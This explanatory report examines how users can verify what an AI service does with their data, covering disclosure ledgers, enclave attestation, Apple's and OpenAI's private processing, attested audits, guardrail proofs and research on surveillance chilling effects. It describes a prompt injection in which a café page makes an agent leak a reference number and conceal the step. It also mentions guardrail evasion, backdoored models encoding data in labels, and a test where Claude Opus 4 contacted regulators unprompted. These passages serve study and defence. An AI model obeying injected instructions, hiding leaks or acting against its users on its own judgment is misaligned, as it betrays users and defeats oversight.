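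A provider could still run two ledgers, sending declarations to one and showing users the other. Both would pass attestation, because both would be running the right software. To prevent this, each ledger generates its own cryptographic keys when it starts, and its public key serves as its identity. The inference service works with only one ledger and reports that ledger's key to the user before she submits any data. When she later reads her declarations, she checks that the signatures lead back to the same key. Another copy of the inference service could also open saved conversations while the user is offline, so the ledger releases the decryption key only to copies that work with it.

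To detect a rollback, the user sends a random number when she asks for her declarations. The ledger signs this number together with the sequence number of her latest declaration. If the sequence number is 12, her software reports an error if any of declarations 1 to 12 is missing or altered.

### A leak that the agent didn't mention

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated CORDE with a *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. In their scenario, a user gives the agent a confidential reference number and asks it not to send it to outside services. She then asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains instructions to open a "verification" address that includes the reference number, and to leave this step out of the answer. The agent opens the address and replies only that the café is open from 7 AM to 7 PM.

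The declaration contains the full address, including the reference number, so the user can see what leaked. She can then report the incident without revealing the number to the provider. A second AI agent, running inside the protected environment, reads the conversation and traces the instruction to the café's page. Its report also needs a declaration before it can go to the provider. In the demonstration, the report did not include the number.

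This is good evidence that the log can expose a leak that the agent conceals, but not that users would notice it, because a script played the user's part. The stated reason was only "execute the model-selected external tool", which would fit almost any request, so a user would have to examine the contents herself. By the time she could read the declaration, the number had already reached the attacker.

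Reading the declarations could be a bigger burden than making them. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Tasks took 154.34 seconds on average with CORDE and 153.66 without it, a difference of 0.44%. The declarations themselves took 0.8 seconds per task, or 0.52%, though the same delay would be a larger share of the total with a faster model. But an average task produced more than 18 declarations, and few people would read that many for every task. Users would probably need software that picks out the unusual ones, and Cloudflare's experience with its alerts suggests that this is hard to do well.

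CORDE also depends on some large assumptions. The hardware must keep the machine's owner out, and its manufacturers must be trustworthy. Somebody competent must also have reviewed the code of both services, because attestation can only confirm which code is running. The automatic check covers much of the agent's code but not, for example, the software that runs the model.

The third assumption is that the provider won't cheat in ways that leave evidence. A provider could declare a message in a code that only it can read, or hide a user's secret in harmless-looking text. Shiina and colleagues assume it would avoid this because the records would remain open to scrutiny. That is fairly plausible for a company whose customers can leave, but less so for a benefits office, whose claimants can't go elsewhere. A provider could also lose the ledger, accidentally or on purpose. Users would then get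 an error and might not be able to tell whether the loss was deliberate.

### CORDE at the benefits office

On its own, putting the office's message sorter into CORDE would do little for the claimant. A case manager reads every message, so the full text would leave the protected environment almost immediately, with a truthful declaration that it went to the case manager. CORDE doesn't track what recipients do with a message afterwards. If the message went into an ordinary archive, a fraud investigator could open it there without a declaration.

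The office would also have to keep the archive inside the protected environment and treat each opening of a message as a disclosure. The claimant could then log in and read, for instance, that a case manager had opened her message on 12 March to assess an urgent request. If a fraud investigator had opened it too, she would see a second entry. The computing load would be small. The ledger in Shiina and colleagues' tests handled about 880 declarations a second, so if 100,000 messages a month were each opened once, it could record a month's openings in about two minutes. Each claimant would have only a few entries to read.

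The office would probably object that people under investigation shouldn't learn about the investigation this way. It could withhold some entries, but CORDE numbers each person's declarations, so a gap in the numbers would alert them. Alternatively, an independent body could read the entries about investigators immediately, and claimants could see them after a fixed delay. Claimants would have to trust that body in the meantime.

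Even with this design, a case manager can photograph the screen or mention the brother in a phone call. The log could show that nobody on the fraud team had opened the message through the office's system, which would rule out the archive login but not gossip between colleagues.

### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used to decide who is eligible for public benefits. The benefits office could argue that a tool that only sorts messages isn't high-risk.

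Three articles contain the main duties:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the text, under which the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor how the system operates.
- **Article 19** requires *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act shows.
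- **Article 26** requires *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, to do the same. European Commission's *Article 26* adds that other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period.

These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending law that set new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

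The required logs may not be much use for checking a scope claim. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't specifically require a benefits system to log each recipient of a message. It also doesn't require the log to be tamper-evident.

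Article 21 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires a provider to give a competent authority access to the logs if the authority makes a reasoned request. The authority must keep the contents confidential. The European Union's July amendments let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, get documentation through the authority that supervises the system when their work requires it.

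None of these articles lets affected people read the logs. Article 26 entitles them only to know that a high-risk system is making or assisting decisions about them. The claimant could complain to a regulator, which might request the logs, or ask the office for her personal data under the GDPR, though such requests have limits. But if the first sign of a breach is a letter from a fraud investigator seven months after she wrote, the office may already have lawfully deleted the log.

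## Attestation and cryptographic proof

CORDE's log is trustworthy only if the benefits office runs the software that writes it. Remote attestation lets a claimant's device check this before it sends anything. Publishing the code isn't enough, because the claimant can't see which program receives her message.

### How a device checks a distant machine

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, explain how the hardware behind a trusted execution environment, or *enclave*, can convince a distant user that a particular program is running inside it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists what the user has to check: that the signature is genuine, that the software is a version she trusts and that the statement is fresh. The exchange has five steps:

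1. The processor hashes the software as it loads it into the enclave. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. The software generates a new pair of keys inside the enclave. The private key never leaves.
3. The claimant's device sends a random number. The processor returns a signed statement containing that number, the measurement and the new public key. It signs with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
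4. The device checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, then looks for the measurement on a published list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the message with the public key from the statement and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Including the public key in the statement prevents a simple fraud, in which the office shows the claimant a genuine statement from an honest machine but receives her message on a different one. The second machine couldn't decrypt a message encrypted with that key.

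As with CORDE, somebody still has to examine the software. The publisher has to release the program, and preferably the source code with instructions for rebuilding it, so that anyone can compute the same hash. The measurement also describes the software only as it was when it loaded. If an attacker uses a bug to take over the program an hour later, the signed statement still looks valid.

### Who the user still has to trust

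Attestation reduces the number of people a user has to trust, but several remain. At the benefits office, they would include:

- the chipmaker, because anyone with its signing keys could forge a statement for a machine with no protection at all
- everyone with physical access to the servers
- the people who examined the software, and whoever maintains the list of approved versions
- the author of the program on the claimant's device that makes the comparison. If she uses the office's website, the office supplies that program too.

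Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that in autumn 2025, researchers with physical access to servers cheaply defeated the enclaves of three chipmakers. The chipmakers usually reply that they don't promise protection against such attacks. That reply doesn't help much when the user distrusts the operator, because an office that runs its own servers has physical access to them.

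In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. The rating is a reason for caution where a national government operates the system, though a city benefits office is a much weaker adversary than an intelligence agency.

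### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-documented system of this kind is Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles requests too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. One reason for building it, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, is that researchers generally can't verify an ordinary cloud service's claim that it doesn't log certain data, and a later version of the service might start logging without anyone outside noticing. This reason applies equally to the benefits office.

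Before sending a request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the user's device asks for a set of machines and checks their attestations. It encrypts the request only for machines whose measurements match a software release in a public, append-only log, so a machine running unlisted software can't decrypt it. This check is much stronger than a published promise because the device applies it automatically, without the user having to read anything.

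Apple also left out features that data centres normally rely on. Staff can't log in to a PCC machine remotely, and the machine can't load new code while running. It has no general-purpose logging, only records that Apple has defined in advance. The software deletes each request after answering it, and the machine discards the keys to its stored data whenever it restarts.

A device may send data to a software version that no outsider has yet been able to examine, because Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of listing it in the log, or when the relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. If that version contained a hidden logging function, researchers could find it later and Apple couldn't remove its entry from the log without detection, but the data would already have leaked.

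An operator might also target one person, for example by tampering with one PCC machine and sending a particular journalist's requests to it. Apple makes this difficult by keeping the user's identity out of the information used to route requests. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user. Only a small subset of machines can decrypt each request, so one compromised machine could decrypt only a small share of the traffic.

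The benefits office couldn't fully copy this part of the design, because it has to know whose claim a message belongs to. Someone there could in principle single out one claimant, but the office could still hide that claimant's identity from the software that chooses a machine.

In October 2024 Apple invited outsiders to test these claims. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log, download each release and run it in a simulated PCC machine. Apple also published the source code of some important components, including the ones that check attestations and filter logs. It offers up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs an attacker's code with full permissions, $250,000 for access to users' request data outside the protected area and $100,000 for running code that the attestation doesn't cover.

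Published results are scarce. Apple gave auditors and selected researchers early access, but neither Apple nor these reviewers seem to have released a full account of the findings. The scarcity of results is weak evidence that PCC is sound, since results would also be scarce if few people had examined the system closely. The tools also run demonstration models, so they are better suited to checking where data can go than how Apple's own models respond.

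Apple fills nearly every role that requires trust. It designs the chips, writes the server software, maintains the log and supplies the iPhone program that checks all three. It does bring in an unaffiliated observer to monitor its checks on newly arrived servers, and the relay belongs to a third party. Otherwise, users depend on researchers being able to detect misconduct by Apple after it happens.

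*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google and Meta also have such systems in production. It describes the privacy benefits as real but weaker than those of end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

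Monitoring for abuse is difficult when a provider promises not to keep its customers' data. OpenAI offers some business customers *zero data retention*, which means it deletes their prompts and the model's answers after processing each request. Its safety systems could therefore examine only one interaction at a time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an OpenAI manager, Aleah Houze, on what this misses. Somebody might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and only the combination would suggest an attack.

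OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. If they find a problem, the customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can act on that signal, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the content.

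The scope claim has an exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its software flags as possible abuse, and staff review them. People on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans aren't covered.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September and has evidently published it, because its developer documentation refers customers to the paper's appendix. The documentation also describes similarly named arrangements under which OpenAI makes different promises.

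| Arrangement | Where content stays | Who at OpenAI may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | Nobody, apart from flagged images |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure | Nobody, apart from flagged images or where the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep content that its software flags as a possible violation | Staff may review that content |

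After written notice, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models and apply one of the other two arrangements. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recommends asking any AI provider where it stores data, how long it keeps the data and what it does with them. If the benefits office built its message sorter on OpenAI's models, a claimant couldn't answer these questions from the documentation, because she wouldn't know which arrangement applied.

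The office could check somewhat more. With the content on its own servers, it could presumably record every time OpenAI's software read a message, and it could compare the alerts it received with any action OpenAI took. It would be harder to confirm that only a category and a severity went back to OpenAI, and the August announcement doesn't describe a way for customers to do so. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains that the company's systems analyse the content, discard it and keep only narrow signals about abuse. OpenAI is therefore promising that its staff can't see the content, but its software still reads it, and a customer who can't inspect that software has to trust that it discards the content.

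Attestation could help verify that an AI system stays within its declared mandate. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that attestation can support stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are awkward because every new version has a new measurement, which somebody has to examine before users can sensibly accept it.

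OpenAI has since begun testing a system closer to Apple's. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of business customers can now have their prompts processed in attested hardware that, in theory, OpenAI's engineers can't see into. The feature is in alpha, with no date for general release. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* mentions plans to also use such technology in ChatGPT and future consumer devices.

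Anthropic initially required businesses using its most capable models to accept 30 days of data retention. In September it announced safeguards that store the data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), alerts go directly to the customer and Anthropic's staff don't need to review anything.

All of these products protect a business from its AI supplier, but the claimant is worried about the business itself, the benefits office. Under Private Safety Processing, the office would receive the full alert about her message, so the arrangement would not keep the message from the fraud team.

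### Tying an audit to the model in use

An auditor can examine one model while the office runs another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prevent this with enclaves. The method also works when the model's owner won't show the auditor the weights and the auditor won't show the owner the test questions.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test.
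2. The auditor and the model's owner each check the enclave's attestation, then send it their material in encrypted form.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single result. It signs a statement that links this result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log.
4. When the model goes into service, another enclave loads it and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave stops.
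5. Each user receives, along with the answer, a signed statement linking the model, her prompt, the answer and the test result.

A user who gets a harmful answer could take that last statement to a regulator as evidence that the test had missed something, and the operator couldn't claim that the answer came from a different model. The design also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

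Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion weights, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The Amazon Web Services enclaves they used work only on ordinary processors, so they had to compress the model.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a general knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed model in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
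| Compressed model, same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a graphics chip | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip, mostly because ordinary processors are slow at this work. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using graphics chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Even the prototype might be affordable for a small job. If each of the benefits office's 100,000 monthly messages took 300 tokens to process, the enclave would cost roughly $1,740 a month, compared with $36 for the graphics chip.

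The protocol lets an owner test a compressed model and then deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the first is a compressed version of the second. Users would then know how the two models are related, but the audit would still cover a slightly different model from the one in use. A strict verifier should insist that the office either test the full model or deploy the compressed one.

Users also have to trust the maker of the enclave, which in the prototype is AWS. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which maker's signature to trust. But the model and the test questions would then leak if the security of any one of those products were broken.

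An attested result is only as reliable as the test that produced it, so small samples and models that recognise a test are still problems. But attestation can show that the office uses the model that passed, which a paper certificate can't.

### Proving that a safety check ran

Proving that a particular safeguard ran takes less work than repeating an audit. Jin and colleagues did this for *guardrails*, programs that check an AI agent's answers or actions and block unsafe ones. A developer may advertise a guardrail and then skip it, and users of a remote service can't tell.

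In a system called proof-of-guardrail, a public program containing the guardrail runs in an enclave, and all of the agent's inputs and outputs must pass through that program. The developer loads the agent afterwards and can keep it secret. For each answer, the enclave can sign a statement containing the program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. Users check the measurement against the published program and the hash against the text they received.

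Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using AWS enclaves. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the checks detected every change. Generating answers and running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave. Producing the signed statement added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a basic one that could run the agent without an enclave, but only $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month.

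Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should advertise a proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in their test, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. The user gets the same valid proof whether or not the guardrail misses something. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail until he finds wording that gets past it. The paper gives the example of a financial news agent that shows a valid proof and still misleads its users.

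Another gap is that, in the experiments, the agent's language model and the guardrail's model ran on other companies' servers, outside the enclave. The attested program specified which services to call, but the attestation couldn't show what they ran. To check that, a user would need the statistical tests for model substitution or a second attestation from the supplier.

At the benefits office, a guardrail might be a short program that deletes references to other people in a claimant's household before the model sees her message. The claimant could verify that the program had run on her message, but she would still want to know how often it fails to delete such references, for example a mention of her brother.

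### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* can replace the trusted chip, though producing one takes far more computation than running the model alone. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The office would first publish a *commitment* to its model's weights, which, like a hash, fixes them without disclosing them. With every label, it would then supply a proof that the committed weights produce that label from the claimant's message. The claimant could check the proof without seeing the weights or relying on a chipmaker to vouch for the machine.

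This is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying *matrices*, or tables of numbers. Suppose the office claims that multiplying two tables *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, gives *C*. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. With a shortcut that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, the verifier picks a random list of numbers *r* and checks whether

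*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This check takes only 3*n*² multiplications, which for *n* = 4,096 is about 50 million instead of 69 billion. With arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, which is negligible when *p* is large.

The shortcut alone isn't a zero-knowledge proof, because the verifier needs to see all three tables. Modern proof systems add cryptography that lets the office commit to the numbers and show that they pass similar checks. This takes a lot of computation because the office has to account for the calculation's intermediate results as well as the final answer. It also has to translate the model's rounded decimals into exact whole-number arithmetic, and some steps involve functions that addition and multiplication can't express directly.

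Researchers have produced such proofs for some neural networks. Bicakci judged in April 2026 that the method still took too much computation for language models with tens of billions of weights, and expected it to become practical only in the medium to long term. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves. Operators who want to prove something today therefore mostly choose hardware attestation.

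A zero-knowledge proof also wouldn't hide the claimant's message from the office, which has to read the message to run the model. *Homomorphic encryption* would, because it lets a computer calculate on data it can't decrypt. It is still several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models.

### A known program with unknown behaviour

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs identify the program that ran, but they don't show that a neural network inside it behaves as the operator declares. If the office's model had learned to mark messages about lodgers as urgent, its hash would be just as stable and its attestation just as valid. The same is true of a model with one of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed.

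An auditor can learn much more from attestation about the ordinary code around the model, because she can read that code. Suppose the attested program accepts only three outputs from the model, "urgent", "not urgent" and "threat of violence", and discards everything else. Whatever the model has learned, it can pass on at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, with each message. That is too little to reveal the brother's name or copy out a sentence, but the model could still mark the message by using "threat of violence" as a code for lodgers. So the auditor could rule out a leak of the text through this program by reading the code, but she would still have to test how the model assigns the labels.

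Bicakci's design for a research funding agency shows what an affected person could receive. The agency wants to keep its model and scoring rules secret, so that applicants can't write for the machine, but applicants want to know that it applied the declared rules to what they actually submitted. For each application, the system produces a signed record containing:

- a hash of the original document, and one of the cleaned-up text that the model read
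- the measurement of the model and scoring rules
- the time
- the model's output

An appeal board can compare this record with the application and the approved versions to detect a substituted model, a missing page or a score changed afterwards. Bicakci stresses that the record doesn't certify that the score was fair, so the design leaves the final decision to a human panel and calls for separate audits and analyses of bias.

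A benefits tribunal could use the same kind of record. If the approved version included the system prompt, a manager who added a line about undeclared income would change the measurement, and the claimant's device would refuse to send her message. But giving the fraud team a login to the archive would not change the measurement, because the archive is a separate program. Before relying on an attestation, the claimant would need to know whether the published list covers every program that can open her message or only the one that runs the AI.

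## Chilling effects of a scope that cannot be checked

The claimant has to write her message before she knows which programs can open it. If she can't tell whether the office passes messages to fraud investigators, she may write as if it did, to be safe. An honest office has this problem too, because she acts on what she believes about it.

Her caution can be rational. Suppose her brother is a short-term guest who doesn't affect her entitlement, but an investigation would harm her 50 times as much as mentioning him would help her, even if it cleared her. She should then leave him out whenever she thinks the chance of an investigation is above 2%. An audit that lowered her suspicion from 10% to 4.5%, like the one in the earlier example, wouldn't change what she writes.

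### From Bentham's prison to Penney's conformity

In the 1780s the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon, a prison with cells in a ring around a central tower. Blinds hide the inspector, so prisoners have to behave as if he is always looking. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault used the design as a model of modern power, which he thought worked best when it was visible but unverifiable. The prisoners end up policing themselves because they can always see the tower but can never check whether anyone is in it.

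The benefits office wants claimants to believe that it isn't looking for fraud in their messages. If it can't prove this, they are left with much the same uncertainty as the prisoners in Bentham's panopticon, which was designed to make them feel watched because they couldn't tell whether anyone was looking.

According to *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026), the psychologists White and Zimbardo were probably the first to call this a chilling effect, in 1975. They used two theories that predict opposite reactions. One is that people who feel exposed in a threatening setting try to blend in, and so censor themselves. The other, *reactance*, is that people who feel their freedom is threatened sometimes insist on using it.

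Lawyers have usually explained chilling effects by fear of punishment, for example under a vague law. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney instead describes them as a form of social conformity. People who aren't sure what is safe do what seems normal, so surveillance also produces more speech that suits those in power. On this account, the claimant may still write to the office, but her message will look like everyone else's. The effect is harder to detect because the number of messages may not fall.

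Penney and Bruce Schneier applied this theory to AI in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, July 2026). They name surveillance, personalisation, uncertainty and authority as mechanisms that increase chilling effects, and argue that the effects add up. In their view, AI adds the ability to read the contents of communications and answer complicated questions about people, which used to take human analysts. At the benefits office, searching 100,000 messages a month for hints of a lodger would once have taken a large staff, so a claimant could reasonably assume that nobody would bother, but she can't assume that now.

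Schneier and Penney fear especially for social progress. They argue that pervasive surveillance would prevent people from experimenting with things that are still illegal, which is partly how same-sex relationships and marijuana use became acceptable. The argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements. Their essay's opening scenario, in which cameras detect and immediately fine every jaywalker, also involves very little uncertainty. People who know exactly what a system punishes can avoid that and do everything else freely. Lawful behaviour is more at risk when outsiders don't know what attracts attention.

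### A six-week experiment in Switzerland

Festic and colleagues produced the best experimental evidence so far that reminders of surveillance make people more guarded in their everyday lives online. They studied *dataveillance*, the continuous, automated collection and analysis of people's online traces by companies and governments.

The experiment ran in September and October 2023. YouGov, a polling company, recruited 1,026 people representative of German-speaking Swiss internet users aged 16 and over, and the analysis covers the 827 who completed at least 12 of the 19 prompts. Participants believed the study was about online news. Every three days they received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic such as dating, health apps or Covid vaccination. At each prompt, each participant had a 70% chance of being randomly assigned a version that mentioned dataveillance, and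 otherwise received one that didn't. For example, one control article covered new abortion bans in American states, and the matching treatment article described women deleting their period-tracking apps because they feared the data could be used against them.

After reading, participants rated how comfortable they would feel sharing their opinion on the topic online. They could also look up sensitive information about the topic and paste in a link, or decline because they weren't comfortable. Some prompts included a personal question, such as whether they had had a Covid vaccination, which they could answer with "I don't feel comfortable answering this question online."

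| Behaviour | Same person, with and without dataveillance | Different people, from no exposure to constant exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing an opinion | 0.17 points less comfortable on a five-point scale | 0.42 points less comfortable (*p* = 0.11) |
| Searching for information | Odds of being comfortable 13% lower | Comfortable at 19 percentage points fewer prompts (*p* = 0.03) |
| Disclosing something personal | Odds of being comfortable 23% lower | 3 percentage points fewer (*p* = 0.39) |

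All three effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and because people were randomly assigned what to read and when, they are good evidence of causation. They are also small. If 80% of people would normally be comfortable, 13% lower odds would reduce that to 77.7%, and 23% lower odds to 75.5%.

The right-hand column compares people who happened to get more of the treatment articles with people who got fewer. Only the result for searching is statistically significant, and Festic and colleagues don't consider the overall pattern robust. They explain this by suggesting that a chilling effect is mostly a short-lived reaction to a situation. Someone who has just read about period-tracking apps is more guarded for a while, then goes back to her usual habits, so a few extra articles over six weeks don't make her more guarded in general.

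That may be right, but the experiment was poorly suited to finding lasting differences. Participants had a 70% chance of getting a treatment article at each of 19 prompts, so nearly everyone got a similar number, about 13 with a standard deviation of only 2. They also differed enormously in how comfortable they were at the start. The estimate for opinions is therefore very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.93 to +0.09, which includes both no effect and effects much larger than 0.17.

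The comparison within one person has the opposite weakness. If an article made somebody more guarded for a month, she would be more guarded at the control prompts too, so the comparison would miss the change. The experiment therefore shows an immediate effect but provides little evidence about whether it builds up. Participants became more comfortable expressing opinions as the study went on, by about 0.23 points from the first prompt to the last, so there is little sign of a build-up there. Their comfort with disclosing personal information fell over the same period. Habit or the order of the topics could explain either trend.

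The estimated effect on opinion sharing also varied between people, from about −0.50 to +0.17, so a minority may have become more willing to speak, as reactance predicts. Women, older people and people with less education were generally less comfortable sharing opinions and searching, but Festic and colleagues found no consistent evidence that dataveillance affected these groups more than others.

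The treatment only slightly raised participants' sense of being watched, which averaged 3.77 out of 5 after the treatment articles and 3.69 after the control articles. Most participants already felt watched, so the experiment measured the effect of one more reminder. The researchers also left out two of the 19 topics, online grooming and household electricity, because the treatment hadn't made participants feel more watched on those topics. Dropping them after seeing this result could make the effects look slightly larger than they were.

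In spring 2024, Festic and colleagues discussed the results with 33 of the participants in focus groups. Some said they held back less in the study than in ordinary life because they trusted the university that ran it. This suggests the experiment understates the effect, though self-reports are weaker evidence than the experiment.

The articles changed how much people thought about surveillance but not whether they could verify it, which is the experiment's main limitation for checking mandates. Readers of the period-tracking article also learned about a frightening consequence. The experiment therefore supports the claim that believing in surveillance makes people hold back, but it doesn't test whether proof of a narrow scope would make them speak more freely.

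### Searches after the Snowden disclosures

Earlier researchers had used a real event. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor. The documents showed how widely the agency collected internet and phone data, but most internet users couldn't tell whether it had collected theirs.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Penney examined more than 81 million views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. He used an *interrupted time series*, in which a researcher fits a trend to the months before an event and checks whether the level or slope changes afterwards. On the most widely reported estimate, views fell by about a fifth, and traffic that had been rising before June 2013 then declined.

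Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, ran a similar study of Google searches in 41 countries. They had people rate how likely each search term was to embarrass the searcher or get her into trouble with the government, then compared searches for sensitive and neutral terms before and after the disclosures. Searches for sensitive terms fell by roughly 5%. The comparison with neutral terms makes this a stronger design than a single trend, because something that reduced all searching would affect neutral terms too.

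Neither study could randomly assign people to hear about Snowden, so another event at about the same time might explain part of the change. For instance, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, and some decline would have followed anyway. The data also record only searches and page views, so they can't show why people searched or read less, or whether a particular person stopped reading.

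Some people may have switched services instead. According to Festic and colleagues' literature review, Rosso and colleagues (2020) found a strong rise in traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, beginning in June 2013. Someone who moves a sensitive search from Google to DuckDuckGo still gets an answer, but a benefits claimant has no other office to write to, so the same fear would more probably stop her from writing at all.

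Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* that counting individual searches reveals little about the wider consequences of surveillance. They interviewed 44 people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, including opposition politicians, journalists and human rights defenders, who had been under government surveillance or strongly suspected it. Interviewees overwhelmingly reported that they censored themselves, and that people avoided anyone they thought the state was watching. They also described a loss of trust that made it harder to organise politically. These accounts show how a chilling effect can spread from one person to a group. But the researchers chose people who already believed they were targets, under governments known for repression, so the interviews can't show how common such effects are elsewhere.

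Sceptics think chilling effects are exaggerated. Penney's post for Princeton CITP, *(Mis)conceptions About the Impact of Surveillance*, quotes several of them. The legal scholar Eric Posner pointed out that American political debate remained robust while surveillance grew. Sklansky noted that people share huge amounts of personal information online and that employees keep sending emails their employers can read.

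Penney replies that sceptics expect something out of Orwell's *1984* and so overlook subtler effects. He is right that a lively debate can still lack some contributions, and casual observation would not reveal a 5% fall in certain searches. But his reply also makes the theory harder to refute, since a sceptic can't point to messages nobody sent. Researchers therefore have to specify in advance what should fall and by how much.

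Some studies have found little or no evidence of chilling effects. A study of German Facebook pages found little sign of self-censorship after a 2017 law on removing hate speech. In a survey in Hong Kong, opponents of the government were more afraid of the national security law than other respondents were, but they protected their privacy better and became more politically active. An experiment with 500 Austrian students found that teaching them about data collection had no significant effect on their behavior. The Austrian result suggests that operators can honestly explain what a system records without necessarily frightening people away.

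### Chatbots that might contact the authorities

In May 2025 many users learned that a chatbot might report them. Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4, including a scenario in which the model worked for a fictional drug company and found evidence of falsified trial data. The model had access to email and instructions to act boldly, and it wrote to regulators. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described the behaviour on X without making the test conditions clear, and critics called it a betrayal of users' trust. Bowman deleted the post and said this couldn't happen in normal use, because it required unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools.

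That was a reasonable explanation, but users had to take Anthropic's word for it. It also depended on what the product allowed the model to do, since a model with access to someone's email account can email a regulator and one in an ordinary chat window can't.

Three months later the issue was the company rather than the model. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that when users seemed to be planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small review team, which could refer imminent threats to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reports that this disclosure was in the middle of a long blog post about mental health. In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, heise online says it asked the company whether it scanned all conversations, which the announcement hadn't made clear. According to Storyboard18, an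 Indian news site, critics also worried about "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home.

The anger shows that many users had assumed a narrower scope than the real one, but not that they then told ChatGPT less. OpenAI could investigate this by running Penney's test on its own records, comparing how often people raised sensitive topics before and after the announcement.

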